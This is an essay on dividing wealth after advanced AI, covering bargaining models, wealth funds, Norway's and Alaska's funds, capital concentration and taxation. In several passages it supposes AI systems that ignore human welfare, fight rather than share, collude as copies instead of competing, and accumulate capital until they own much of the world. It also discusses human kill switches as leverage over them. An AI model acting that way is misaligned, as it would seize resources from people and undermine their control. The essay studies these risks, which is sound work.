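The proof assumes that the AI attaches no value to human welfare and that at least two identical human groups can each supply what it needs. In the model, each group names the payoff it requires, and the AI buys from a group that asks for the least. That group receives what it named, and every other group receives d, the payoff it would have without a deal. The proof also assumes that d is lower than b, a group's payoff before AI existed.

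Under these conditions, the group that gets the deal also ends up with d. Suppose it received a larger amount, w. Another group, left with d, could have asked for slightly less than w, and the AI would have chosen that group instead. The groups therefore undercut one another down to d, and none will accept less because it would then be better off without a deal. This holds however much the AI needs what the groups offer. If the groups differ only in what they would have without a deal, the chosen group gets at most the second-lowest of those amounts.

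Humans could do far better together. Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people can produce 40% of its full output without them. By Mohseni's calculation, it will give up at most the other 60% of all resources to secure their cooperation. If two or more such AIs compete for the whole human population, and people can work with only one of them, the AIs will bid the human share up to 60%, provided that this is enough to sustain human labour and institutions.

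People might get much less if they undercut one another. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive, and people would lose 80% of their pre-AI payoff if no agreement were reached. By Mohseni's formula, d is equivalent to living on about 1.4% of the world's resources. People would need 10% to be as well off as they were before. With the same dependence on humans, a united humanity facing rival AI systems could therefore get 60%, while divided humans facing a single system could get less than 2%.

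Staying united would be hard. Each group could win the whole contract by secretly asking for a little less than the others, which is how cartels usually break down. If only one small group controls what the AI needs, that group can hold out for a high price, but it has no obligation to share the money. Unity also helps less as the AI becomes more independent. An AI that could produce 95% of its output alone would give even a united humanity no more than 5%. Several AI systems that were copies of one model might also refuse to bid against each other.

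### Joint and separate ways to own capital

Governments could organise some of this pooling. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare the main proposals for sharing wealth when machines do most of the work. They ask how much control each proposal would give citizens over the machines, companies and other capital that produce the income, leaving aside how governments would raise the money.

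| Proposal | Who controls the capital | What each person has |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state can tax and regulate | A regular payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, as a shareholder | A benefit from the fund's income |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, as a shareholder | Shares and the dividends they pay |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen, physically | Equipment that its owner can redirect, shut down or destroy |

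A basic income can make people rich without giving them a share of the world's capital. Trammell and Ho share the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that governments might stop paying people whose work they no longer need, but they see a reason for optimism in the large payments that nearly every developed country already makes to retired and disabled people, whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable. Taxpayers in effect enforce this system on one another, since each pays for the courts that make the others pay, but a basic income depends on that arrangement continuing.

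A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government, resembles the collective reading on a national scale. The state votes as a shareholder and keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where it would be harder to tax. A fund also avoids some of the coordination problems of small owners. If ten million people split a tenth of a company equally, few of them would bother to study what they were voting on, while a fund with the same tenth could cast one large vote.

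Universal basic capital is closer to the individual reading, because each person owns shares and can use them without asking the state. If everyone received equal shares, the baseline would be an equal split instead of present holdings. Governments might also have to restrict sales to keep people from selling all their shares. Trammell and Ho point out that more direct ownership doesn't always mean more control. A democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively could influence companies more than millions of separate shareholders would.

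They also note that a joint fund may be cheaper to run, especially if only large investors can buy into private companies. But people can pool their investments without giving up separate ownership. Members of an investment fund can each own units and receive their part of the profits, while one manager invests all the money. They have to trust the manager, though, and they usually leave shareholder votes to the manager.

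Trammell and Ho use kill switches to illustrate the greatest possible control, and stress that a badly designed scheme would be extremely dangerous. Such control is meant to give people something like the power to strike after they have lost their jobs. Mohseni's model implies a limit on how much this could achieve. If an AI doesn't need people or care about them, but people could destroy 10% of what it could produce, it would accept a human share of just under 10% to avoid the damage, but would fight rather than give them more.

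That power would shrink as AI production grew, unless people kept fitting switches to new machines. People could also use it against each other. If Ben could shut down a power station, he could threaten Ann as well as an AI, and so could anyone who persuaded or blackmailed him. Kill switches might therefore protect individual shares from seizure but make threats much more common.

Timing matters for all these schemes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, list wealth funds and universal basic capital among the measures to prepare before AI replaces most labour. They also include windfall clauses, voluntary promises by companies to share exceptionally high profits. Owning shares early insures the public against uncertainty about how AI will develop, without discouraging investment as a tax on ordinary returns would.

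### How Norway and Alaska divide control and income

Norway's oil fund is an example of a joint share to which nobody has a separate claim. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a news item from the public broadcaster NRK. That is roughly 3.9 million kroner for each of the country's approximately 5.6 million people, but no Norwegian can sell or withdraw that amount. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy and the central bank runs the fund, as Norges Bank Investment Management explains. People benefit through public services, which Trammell and Ho compare to universal basic services instead of cash.

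Alaska's Permanent Fund also belongs to the public, but part of its income goes directly to residents. The fund had grown to $91.9 billion by its latest annual report, as summarised in Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). In 2026 the state legislature set the dividend at $1,000 a person, and nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Mark Sabbatini of the *Juneau Independent* reported that the additional $200 for energy relief came from unexpectedly high oil revenue.

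The fund is worth about $153,000 per recipient, so the basic dividend of $1,000 is less than 1% of that. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports that $4.0 billion from the fund goes to the current year's state budget and dividend together. The dividend accounts for just under $600 million of it, or about 15%. Residents may benefit from the rest through schools, roads and lower taxes, but they can't choose to take it in cash.

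Politicians can also change the dividend from year to year. It was about $1,700 in 2024. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the governor proposed roughly $3,900 for 2025 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest amount in the fund's history after inflation. The latest annual report shows a return of 12.42%, but the basic dividend stayed at $1,000. Alaskans have two of Christiano's remedies, equal dividends and a vote for the legislators who set them, and the joint fund is still growing, but no resident is guaranteed a particular income.

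### Spending and saving

A fund that pays its members can grow more slowly than the wealth of an AI that saves everything. Alaska is withdrawing about 4.4% of its fund's value for the current year's budget and dividend. Suppose humans own 99% of the world and an AI owns 1%, and all capital earns 10% a year. Humans spend 4% of their wealth each year, so it grows by 6%, while the AI reinvests its whole return. The human share falls to 97.9% after 20 years and to 71% after a century, even if nobody cheats, fights or invests badly.

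Humans could prevent this by spending less. The Norwegian fund took in 94 billion kroner in the first half of 2026 and had no withdrawals, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's accounts, but it receives oil money, which most savers don't. Governments could also tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood model an economy in which AI systems own much of the capital and use it for their own purposes. They calculate that the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is about 4% in a simple version of the model. If people spent the revenue, human and AI wealth would both grow by 6% a year, and humans' combined share would stay at 99%. Governments would have to be strong enough to make the AI systems pay.

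## What happens to individual shares when only the total is protected?

Humans who spend part of their returns fall behind an AI that reinvests everything. The same can happen between two people. If Ann reinvests more of her income than Ben, or earns a better return, her share will grow each year at his expense, and a promise that covers only humanity's total doesn't prevent this.

Christiano set out the basic logic in 2014 with a deliberately naive model of growth. In the model, people use this year's resources to produce next year's, and whoever controls resources also controls what those resources produce. If everyone reinvests everything, total resources grow but nobody's share changes. If some holders spend part of what they have, their shares shrink until the most patient holders own nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing. Christiano didn't think the model fitted the present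 world, mainly because the most important resource is people, and today's owners can't control the next generation of workers. He thought machine intelligence might make the model much more accurate, because owners can keep control of machines.

### How saving and returns change a share

Write sᵢ for a holder's share, rᵢ for the yearly return on its wealth and aᵢ for the fraction of that return it reinvests. The holder's wealth then grows by aᵢrᵢ a year, and its share changes to

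$$s_i(t+1)=s_i(t)\,\frac{1+a_i r_i}{1+\bar g},\qquad \bar g=\sum_j s_j(t)\,a_j r_j.$$

Here ḡ is the growth rate of the world's wealth, the average of everyone's growth rates weighted by their shares. A holder's share rises when their saving rate times their return is above this average, and falls when it is below.

Suppose all capital earns 20% a year. Ann reinvests 90% of her return, Ben 50% and the AI all of it, so their wealth grows by 18%, 10% and 20%. Average growth in the first year is 14.9%.

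| Years | Ann | Ben | AI | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 24.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 94.5% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 0.05% | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| 200 | 67.5% | almost 0% | 32.5% | 67.5% |

Ben loses his share first, and nearly everything he loses in the first 50 years goes to Ann. Her share peaks just short of 95% after almost 60 years. Then she starts losing to the AI, which owns about a third of the world after 200 years and overtakes her after about 244. The human total isn't preserved either, but Ben's share is gone long before the AI takes a large part of that total.

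Protecting the total would barely help Ben. Suppose a government taxes the AI just enough each year to hold its share at 1%, and people spend the revenue. After 50 years Ann has 97.1% and Ben has 1.9%, compared with the 1.8% he would have had without the tax.

Ben is 117 times richer than when he started, because his wealth has grown by 10% a year. Whether a gap like this matters when everyone is rich is a separate question. Ben's share would shrink just as fast even if he reinvested everything, if he could earn only 10% a year while Ann earned 20%.

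### What economists have proved about patience

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that in a society where people differ in patience, the patient would eventually own all the capital and the impatient would own none. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved this for an economy already in a steady state where households can't borrow against their future wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013) showed in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that the economy does reach that state. In their model, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

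The mechanism depends on returns that fall as capital accumulates. Suppose one household will save if it earns at least 3% a year, and another needs 5%. Once the return drops below 5%, the second household starts spending its wealth, while the first keeps buying capital. The process ends when the return reaches 3% and the first household owns everything. Mitra and Sorger also proved that the result is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without someone else losing. An extremely unequal division can therefore arise without fraud, monopoly or market failure.

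Returns don't fall in the example of Ann and Ben. Takashi Hayashi, an economist at the University of Glasgow, explains that when the interest rate stays constant, the standard model implies that one class of households runs its wealth down towards zero or a bare subsistence level, while the other grows richer without limit. Ben is in the second class, since his wealth doubles about every seven years. But Ann's doubles about every four, so his share still approaches zero.

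Complete concentration of wealth isn't inevitable. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) studies an economy where machines can substitute for workers and new people keep arriving with no wealth. In the long run, the most patient people may own everything, or others may keep some capital too. Governments can move the economy to the outcome where others keep some by issuing public debt, taxing labour income or subsidising capital, though the labour tax would have no effect once nobody earned labour income.

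In Ramsey's divided society, people without capital still earn wages. This is a large part of why the conjecture has seemed more like a curiosity than a forecast, but full automation might eliminate those wages.

### Why full automation would remove a check on wealth

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

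They think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed labour. A carpenter with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. When the rich accumulate more capital, each machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so part of the benefit goes to people who own no capital.

How strong this check is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker. Suppose capital receives 40% of all income at first, and capital per worker then grows to k times its original level. With no other change in technology, the capital share becomes

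$$\frac{0.4\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}}{0.4\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+0.6}.$$

If capital per worker grows a hundredfold, the capital share falls below 1% when σ is 0.5, stays at 40% when σ is 1, and rises to 87% when σ is 2. The actual capital share in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. It hasn't collapsed, because inventions have also enabled each worker to use more machinery. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States.

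Under full automation, robots could build, run and repair other robots, so adding more of them wouldn't require more human workers. Owners could keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns or raising wages, and nearly all income would eventually go to them. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that every good has a close machine-made substitute and that machines are plentiful. People could still have jobs, and wages could even be very high while making up a tiny part of total income.

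### How unequally people own capital now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give these figures:

| Measure | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national figure on record for income (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
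| US ownership of listed shares | well over 0.9 |

The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the listed shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

If everyone held the same mix of assets, replacing all wages with capital income would raise the income Gini to about 0.75, the same as the wealth Gini. But the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. An ordinary house can't help make chips, robots or electricity, and the very rich of the future are unlikely to want it. Company shares should gain much more from automation, and their ownership is much more concentrated.

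Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini of, say, 0.95. This figure is an illustration, not a model estimate, and it assumes that everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return, and that nobody's fortune suffers a shock. They expect the rich to save a larger fraction of their income and earn higher returns, which would push the Gini closer to 1.

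The evidence for this is reasonably good for the present. Richer people save a larger fraction of their income at every level of the distribution, not only near subsistence. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and argued that they could afford better managers and had more opportunities. It is less clear whether the pattern would last for generations, because great fortunes have usually broken up. In a June 2026 discussion with Patel and Trammell, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, pointed out that tycoons have tended to want admiration as well as money, and have ended up building libraries. Trammell and Patel answered that heirs squandered many fortunes and foundations gave others away, and that neither has to happen if owners live much longer or tie up their money in trusts. A few people who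 never stop accumulating would be enough, because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's.

American foundations, unlike trusts, usually have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. When capital earns 6%, a foundation that spends the minimum grows by only about 1% a year. If capital earned 20%, it would grow by about 15% a year, well ahead of Ben.

Attitudes to risk also affect whose share grows. Suppose an investment either triples or falls to a tenth of its value each year, with equal chances. It grows by 55% a year on average, but one good year and one bad year leave only 30% of the original sum. Someone who put everything into it would almost certainly be ruined eventually, although their *expected* wealth would be enormous. Someone who kept a fifth of their wealth in it, and the rest in something that safely earned 20%, would grow their wealth by about 24% a year in the long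 run. The Kelly rule is a formula for choosing this kind of balance. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the probability that people who roughly follow the rule own nearly everything approaches 1 over time.

Income inequality between countries could grow too. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because imported machinery makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when machines no longer need workers. Each country's income per person would then be roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but payments for natural resources make up only about 5% of world income. In the interview, Trammell advised poor countries to start buying stakes in companies around the world now.

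All of this is about inequality between humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees in *Dos Capital* (January 2026) that extreme concentration follows from the premises, but objects that they include an unstated assumption that humans remain the main owners of capital. If AI systems can own property, he expects the best investors to be AI systems instructed to maximise returns, and these systems to end up owning all the capital. The example of an AI that owns a third of the world after 200 years illustrates a mild version of the same objection.

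### Are the best AI investments closed to the public?

Part of Trammell and Patel's case for unequal returns is that the public usually can't buy shares in young firms while they are private and expanding very quickly. Such firms produce much of an economy's growth. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time of the essay. One explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, and only large investors can pay experts to examine it.

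By June 2026 Trammell had softened the point. He said in the interview that well under 20% of the market value of large American companies was private, that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed likely to go public soon, and that AI might make the paperwork for doing so cheaper.

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can own part of it and share in its later returns.

But a company may list only after its earlier owners have made most of the gain. Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, and the company was later planning to raise money at 170 times that while still private. Being allowed to buy shares also doesn't help people without savings. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Listings therefore weaken the argument that Ben must earn a lower return than Ann, but the two still start from unequal positions.

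### Would wages really disappear?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines perfectly replace people in every task, or if capital grows for ever and far outpaces wages.

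Capital can keep growing forever only if new machines always earn enough for people to keep building them. Rapid progress makes this harder, because last year's chips lose value when better ones appear. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top of that, every new machine has to earn at least 33% of its price each year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, capital stops growing. Capital might then receive 70% or 80% of income, and workers would still receive the rest.

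The hurdle is high by today's standards but might be low for machines that copy themselves. A robot factory that could build another like it in a year would earn about 100% a year. Land or energy could eventually become scarce and lower the return. Trammell and Patel expect that to take a long time, but neither side has evidence about an economy so unlike the present one. The data so far don't settle the question either. According to Haver Analytics, labour's share of income in US private business fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, and AI had not caused a further fall by early 2026.

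Trammell gave a fuller answer in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which takes seriously the possibility that people will always want some things from other humans, such as live music. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human services L is

$$u(K,L)=10\,(1-e^{-K})+(1-e^{-L}).$$

Human services matter little here, since they can add at most 1 to the value of a life that machines can raise to 10. But human labour is limited. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value a little more of each good, labour's share of spending rises from 12% when K is 2 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then, people are so well supplied with machine-made goods that they spend almost everything on human services.

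Trammell nonetheless thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero, because inventors keep finding new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and tents they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers, but they bought cars and phones instead. Some owners may also always want more capital, whether to settle other galaxies or to be richer than a rival. One such person could in principle grow rich enough to bring labour's share of the whole economy close to zero.

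The Mongolian example is persuasive about goods, but it comes from a time when people were still needed to make the new inventions, so it can't show how much people will pay for human company when that is the only thing humans still supply. The exact final labour share matters less than it may seem. As Forethought's essay points out, almost everybody would depend on capital if the share were 5%, or if it were larger but went mostly to a few star performers.

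Wages that lasted would make a real difference to Ben, because he could save out of them. Leave the AI aside for a moment, and suppose that Ben adds savings from his wages worth a fraction v of the world's wealth each year. Ann's wealth grows at the rate g_A and Ben's existing wealth at the slower rate g_B. His share then settles at

$$s_B=\frac{v}{g_A-g_B}.$$

With growth rates of 18% and 10%, wage savings worth 1% of world wealth a year would keep Ben's share at 12.5% instead of letting it fall to zero. That is less than a third of his original 39%. If total wages grew more slowly than the world's wealth, that 1% would shrink, and so would his share. Albrecht's argument shows that wages can protect workers somewhat against complete concentration, but not that anyone would keep the share they have today.

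### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht replies that workers would pay for it as long as people still earn wages. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will save less when taxed, until machines are scarce enough to earn the old return plus the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

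Suppose an economy has σ = 1, capital receives 40% of income, savers require a 4% return after tax, and capital does not wear out. With a 50% tax on capital income, capital must earn 8% before tax. Owners let the capital stock shrink by about two thirds, and output and wages both fall by 37%. Even if the government gave all the revenue to workers, their total income would be 16% lower than before the tax, although their share of all income would rise from 60% to 80%.

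So the tax can make workers poorer, as Albrecht argues, and still make incomes more equal, as Trammell and Patel argue. Mowshowitz noticed the same mismatch, and thinks Albrecht is really concerned with how much workers can consume. Anyone who wants to preserve shares for their own sake would count the tax as a success, but Ben might not if it left him with a larger share of a much poorer world.

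If automation is complete, the objection about wages disappears because there are no wages to reduce, but the damage to growth gets worse. Today, long-run growth comes mostly from better technology. In an automated economy it would come from saving, so a tax that discouraged saving would slow growth permanently. Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth because they think only a tax of this kind would keep wealth itself widely spread.

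### Rules that would hold each share steady

To keep Ann at 60%, Ben at 39% and the AI at 1%, a government has to make their wealth grow at the same rate. It could do this by slowing down the fast savers. Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum rate of spending for individuals, like the one for foundations. If Ann and the AI had to spend half of their returns, as Ben does, everyone's wealth would grow by 10% a year.

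The government could also move wealth between them. In the first year the average growth rate is 14.9%. Ann would have to pay 3.1% of her wealth and the AI 5.1% of its own, and Ben would receive an amount equal to 4.9% of his. Repeating this every year would keep the wealth of all three growing at 14.9%, if Ben reinvested the whole payment and nobody changed their other habits.

| Rule | Shares after 50 years (Ann, Ben, AI) | World's wealth, as a multiple of the start | Ben's wealth, as a multiple of the start |
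|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5%, 1.8%, 3.7% | 2,490 | 117 |
| Everyone spends half of their return | 60%, 39%, 1% | 117 | 117 |
| Yearly transfers | 60%, 39%, 1% | 1,040 | 1,040 |

The spending rule preserves Ben's share without making him any richer. It stops Ann and the AI from getting further ahead, and leaves the world with less than a twentieth of the wealth it would otherwise have had. Mowshowitz adds that on a cosmic scale such a rule could mean burning through stars and galaxies for no purpose. Transfers make Ben nearly nine times richer than he would be with no rule, but the world is less than half as rich as it would have been, and Ann has about a quarter of what she would have had. The real losses would probably be larger, because Ann might save less if she knew that part of her savings would go to Ben. Ben might also spend the payments. Trammell and Patel mention that a government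 might need to set a *maximum* rate of spending for poorer people, so that they didn't use up the assets they and their descendants would depend on.

Other taxes harm growth less but also do less to hold shares steady. A constant tax on spending doesn't discourage saving, since people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as the main source of revenue once wages have shrunk but humans are still the main consumers. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell agrees that a flat tax on spending, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would be the efficient choice in a simple automated economy. But where large investors earn higher returns than small ones, the tax would still let capital become completely concentrated.

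The tax could leave Ben worse off at first. In the first year he spends 3.9% of the world's wealth and Ann spends 1.2%, so he would pay more than three times as much tax as she does and get the same amount back. The AI would pay nothing because it spends nothing. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on AI-owned capital would make it pay too.

Taxing natural resources doesn't discourage investment, because the supply of land is fixed and land can't be moved abroad. But the tax can't raise enough to fund the transfers to Ben, which need 1.9% of the world's wealth in the first year alone. If resources earn 5% of all income and capital returns 20% a year, a 100% tax on resource income would raise 1% of the world's wealth each year.

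Governments could also tax what Korinek and Lockwood call *rents*, meaning profits beyond the minimum that would have persuaded investors to invest. If Ann's wealth grows faster because she owns a monopoly, taxing that extra profit heavily would slow her gains without slowing economic growth. The tax wouldn't reduce a lead that came only from saving more. Rents are also hard to identify, because a very high profit may be a fair reward for taking a risk on which most investors lost money.

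An inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than a yearly wealth tax, since about half of what people leave behind is money they had kept in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. Mowshowitz doubts that this would work when the rich may stop dying of old age and AI systems don't age.

Any tax on capital also gives owners a reason to move it. Suppose investors have equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 20%, it takes just over two. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they are easier to build anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space. Countries could agree on a common tax, but a tax haven might grow so fast that the others could no longer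 afford to punish it. Trammell and Patel think this may one day be the world's most pressing problem, and they have only modest hope that AI can help countries monitor one another and keep their promises.

### What decides between concentration, entrenchment and equality

Ben's life can turn out very differently even if the human total is fixed. The table varies only the saving rates, assuming that the AI stays at exactly 1% and that all capital earns 20%.

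| Saving rates | Ann after 50 years | Ben after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 90%, Ben 50% | 97.1% | 1.9% |
| Both 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Ann 50%, Ben 90% | 4.4% | 94.6% |

In the first case, wealth becomes concentrated. In the second, the present gap persists as long as Ann and Ben keep saving alike. In the third, Ben overtakes Ann after about six years and then becomes far richer, so they are equal only briefly. Lasting equality needs something that makes large fortunes grow more slowly than small ones, such as a progressive tax or heirs who divide and spend what they inherit. The forces that Trammell and Patel describe make large fortunes grow faster, because the rich tend to save more and find better investments. Without wages or redistribution to offset those forces, concentration is the most likely of the three outcomes.

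Concentration can also become entrenched. If Ann's descendants and Ben's began saving at the same rate after 50 years, their shares would freeze at 97.1% and 1.9%. A government that wanted to close the gap would find it easier to start early. With no limit on the growth of her wealth, Ann would own about three quarters of what humans have after ten years and nearly all of it after fifty, and she might use that wealth to influence tax law.

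## Does fixing each person's share entrench inequality?

A government that made everyone's wealth grow at the same rate would stop Ann from getting further ahead of Ben, but it would also stop Ben from catching up. Ben would keep his 39% share but could never have much more.

### Why exact shares are a freeze

Suppose that no human's share may fall, and write gᵢ for the number of points that person i gains. Shares sum to 100%, so anything the humans gain together has to come from AI. If AI's share goes from a(0) to a(1), then

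$$g_i\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i\in H,\qquad \sum_{i\in H} g_i=a(0)-a(1)\le a(0).$$

Nobody can gain more than AI's starting share, because everyone's gains together can't exceed it. If an AI starts with 1% of the world, Ben can reach 40% at most, and only by getting everything the AI had. If AI starts with nothing, no share can change. Ben could overtake Ann only if AI's starting share were larger than the 21-point gap between them.

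Fixing each person's share would completely entrench present inequality, though it wouldn't keep anyone poor. If the world's wealth grew a hundredfold, so would Ben's. But Ann couldn't give part of her fortune to Ben or to a newborn child, because her share would fall. Even if Ben invented a better battery, he could grow richer only as fast as everyone else did.

The guarantee might cover only the transition to powerful AI, so that everyone comes through with the share they had before and Ben is then free to catch up. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises an argument that Ben would have no way to do so. Once AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can rise by working. If everyone also has an equally good AI investment adviser, all fortunes earn the same return and the distribution hardly changes. Inequality could also grow in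 the years just before, since stock in AI companies might multiply in value and create trillionaires who then stay ahead. On this argument, a temporary guarantee would have much the same effect as a permanent one, except that people who saved more would still gain on people who saved less.

### Forbidding only losses to AI

A weaker rule could protect people from AI and leave tax, gifts and trade among humans alone. To state it, split the change in each person's share into hᵢ, the part that comes from other humans, and mᵢ, the part that comes from AI:

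$$s_i(1)-s_i(0)=h_i+m_i,\qquad \sum_{i\in H}h_i=0.$$

The rule requires mᵢ to be zero or more for each person. The hᵢ can be positive or negative, but they sum to zero across everyone because one human's gain is another's loss. Humanity's total therefore can't fall, so the rule implies the collective reading.

A rule that only forbids AI from taking a person's share is slightly stronger than the collective reading, which protects only humanity's total. Suppose an AI takes 10 points from Ben while Ann wins 10 points from the AI. The human total is still 99%, but the rule forbids what happened to Ben. If Ann takes the 10 points directly from Ben, the rule allows it. Ben ends up with 29% in both cases, so he may not see why the law should treat them differently. A defender could answer that courts, elections and taxes already exist to settle disputes between people, and that nothing comparable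 exists for disputes with AI.

The rule is also hard to apply when nobody takes anything. If Ben's wealth grows by 10% a year while Ann's and the AI's grow faster, his share falls, and someone has to decide how much of the fall to blame on AI. The simplest method is to hold the AI's share constant and treat any other change in shares as a matter between humans. But as the earlier example of a tax on the AI showed, that barely slows the fall in Ben's share.

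Inequality under this rule therefore depends on politics. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy in the far future, argues that democratic institutions could still commit to peaceful redistribution after transformative AI and the settlement of space.

Rudolf Laine is much less hopeful. In his essay on capital after AGI, he warned that power imbalances might become permanent. He relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which Walter Scheidel found that large reductions came from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. Laine also expects governments to be too busy courting the owners of capital to redistribute much of it.

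A commenter on LessWrong expected the public to become less accepting of inequality once AI did all the work. The commenter argued that people accept it now partly because they think it rewards hard work and partly because they hope to be rich one day, and that neither reason would make sense any more. This seems plausible as a prediction of what voters will want, but a change in opinion wouldn't give them any more power over owners who no longer need them.

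### Starting from equal shares

If the baseline were equal shares, guaranteeing each person's share would lock in equality instead of Ann's lead. But Ann would have to hand over 10.5 points on the first day, and she would probably resist.

Ann might object less to an equal division of things that nobody owns yet. Suppose she and Ben keep what they have on Earth and split the resources of space equally. If those resources are worth ten times as much as everything humans own now, Ann ends up with 51% of human wealth and Ben with 49%. If they are worth a thousand times as much, the gap almost vanishes. Ann's share falls by nearly ten points, though she has given up nothing. Guaranteeing each person's present share would forbid even this division, which is a good reason to oppose such a guarantee.

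Equal shares are also easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such agreements to mutual insurance, in which people pool money to compensate whoever suffers a loss. Its example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of ending up with 90% of the world's resources or with 10%. A country that values every doubling of its resources equally would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 30%, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. Agreeing to take half each is far better for both. Ann already knows that she is ahead, so she has no reason to make this kind of insurance agreement with Ben.

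Any equal division needs a rule about who counts as a person. If Ann made nine copies of herself and each copy counted, she would control ten of eleven equal shares, and Ben's share would fall from half to about 9%. The law could treat all copies as one person, but it would be harder to deal with someone who had thousands of children and secretly made sure they all shared the same goals. Counting only people who were alive on a certain date would remove the incentive to create more people to gain shares, but it would leave everyone born later dependent on gifts and inheritance.

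### Claims on space in *AI 2040*

The most detailed public argument about these choices concerns *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The forecasters put their ideas about dividing up the universe in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they feared descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

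In the epilogue, people receive claims on the resources of space. One reader estimated each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. People can trade their claims for assets on Earth, and some buy up other people's galaxies. Those who were already rich end up with most of the galaxies. Slavery and torture are illegal everywhere. The epilogue also includes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically.

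The supplement describes two ways to slow the buying. One is a waiting period before anyone can sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic. The other is to hand out 10% of resources at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. The supplement also suggests that every probe to another star system might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce property rights by preventing settlers from seizing what belongs to others.

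These terms combine all three ways of loosening the individual reading. Everyone starts with a claim, humans can trade freely with one another, and a generous income on Earth protects people who sell. The result is still very unequal, mainly because of the trading.

### Should people be able to sell their claims?

A critic on LessWrong called the scenario as a whole better than at least 95% of the futures they expected, but objected to this part of it. The rich end up in control only because people can sell their claims, and the critic pointed out that this is a choice and not a law of nature. (The whole argument assumes that property rights survive superintelligence, which *On Owning Galaxies* puts down to a lack of imagination.)

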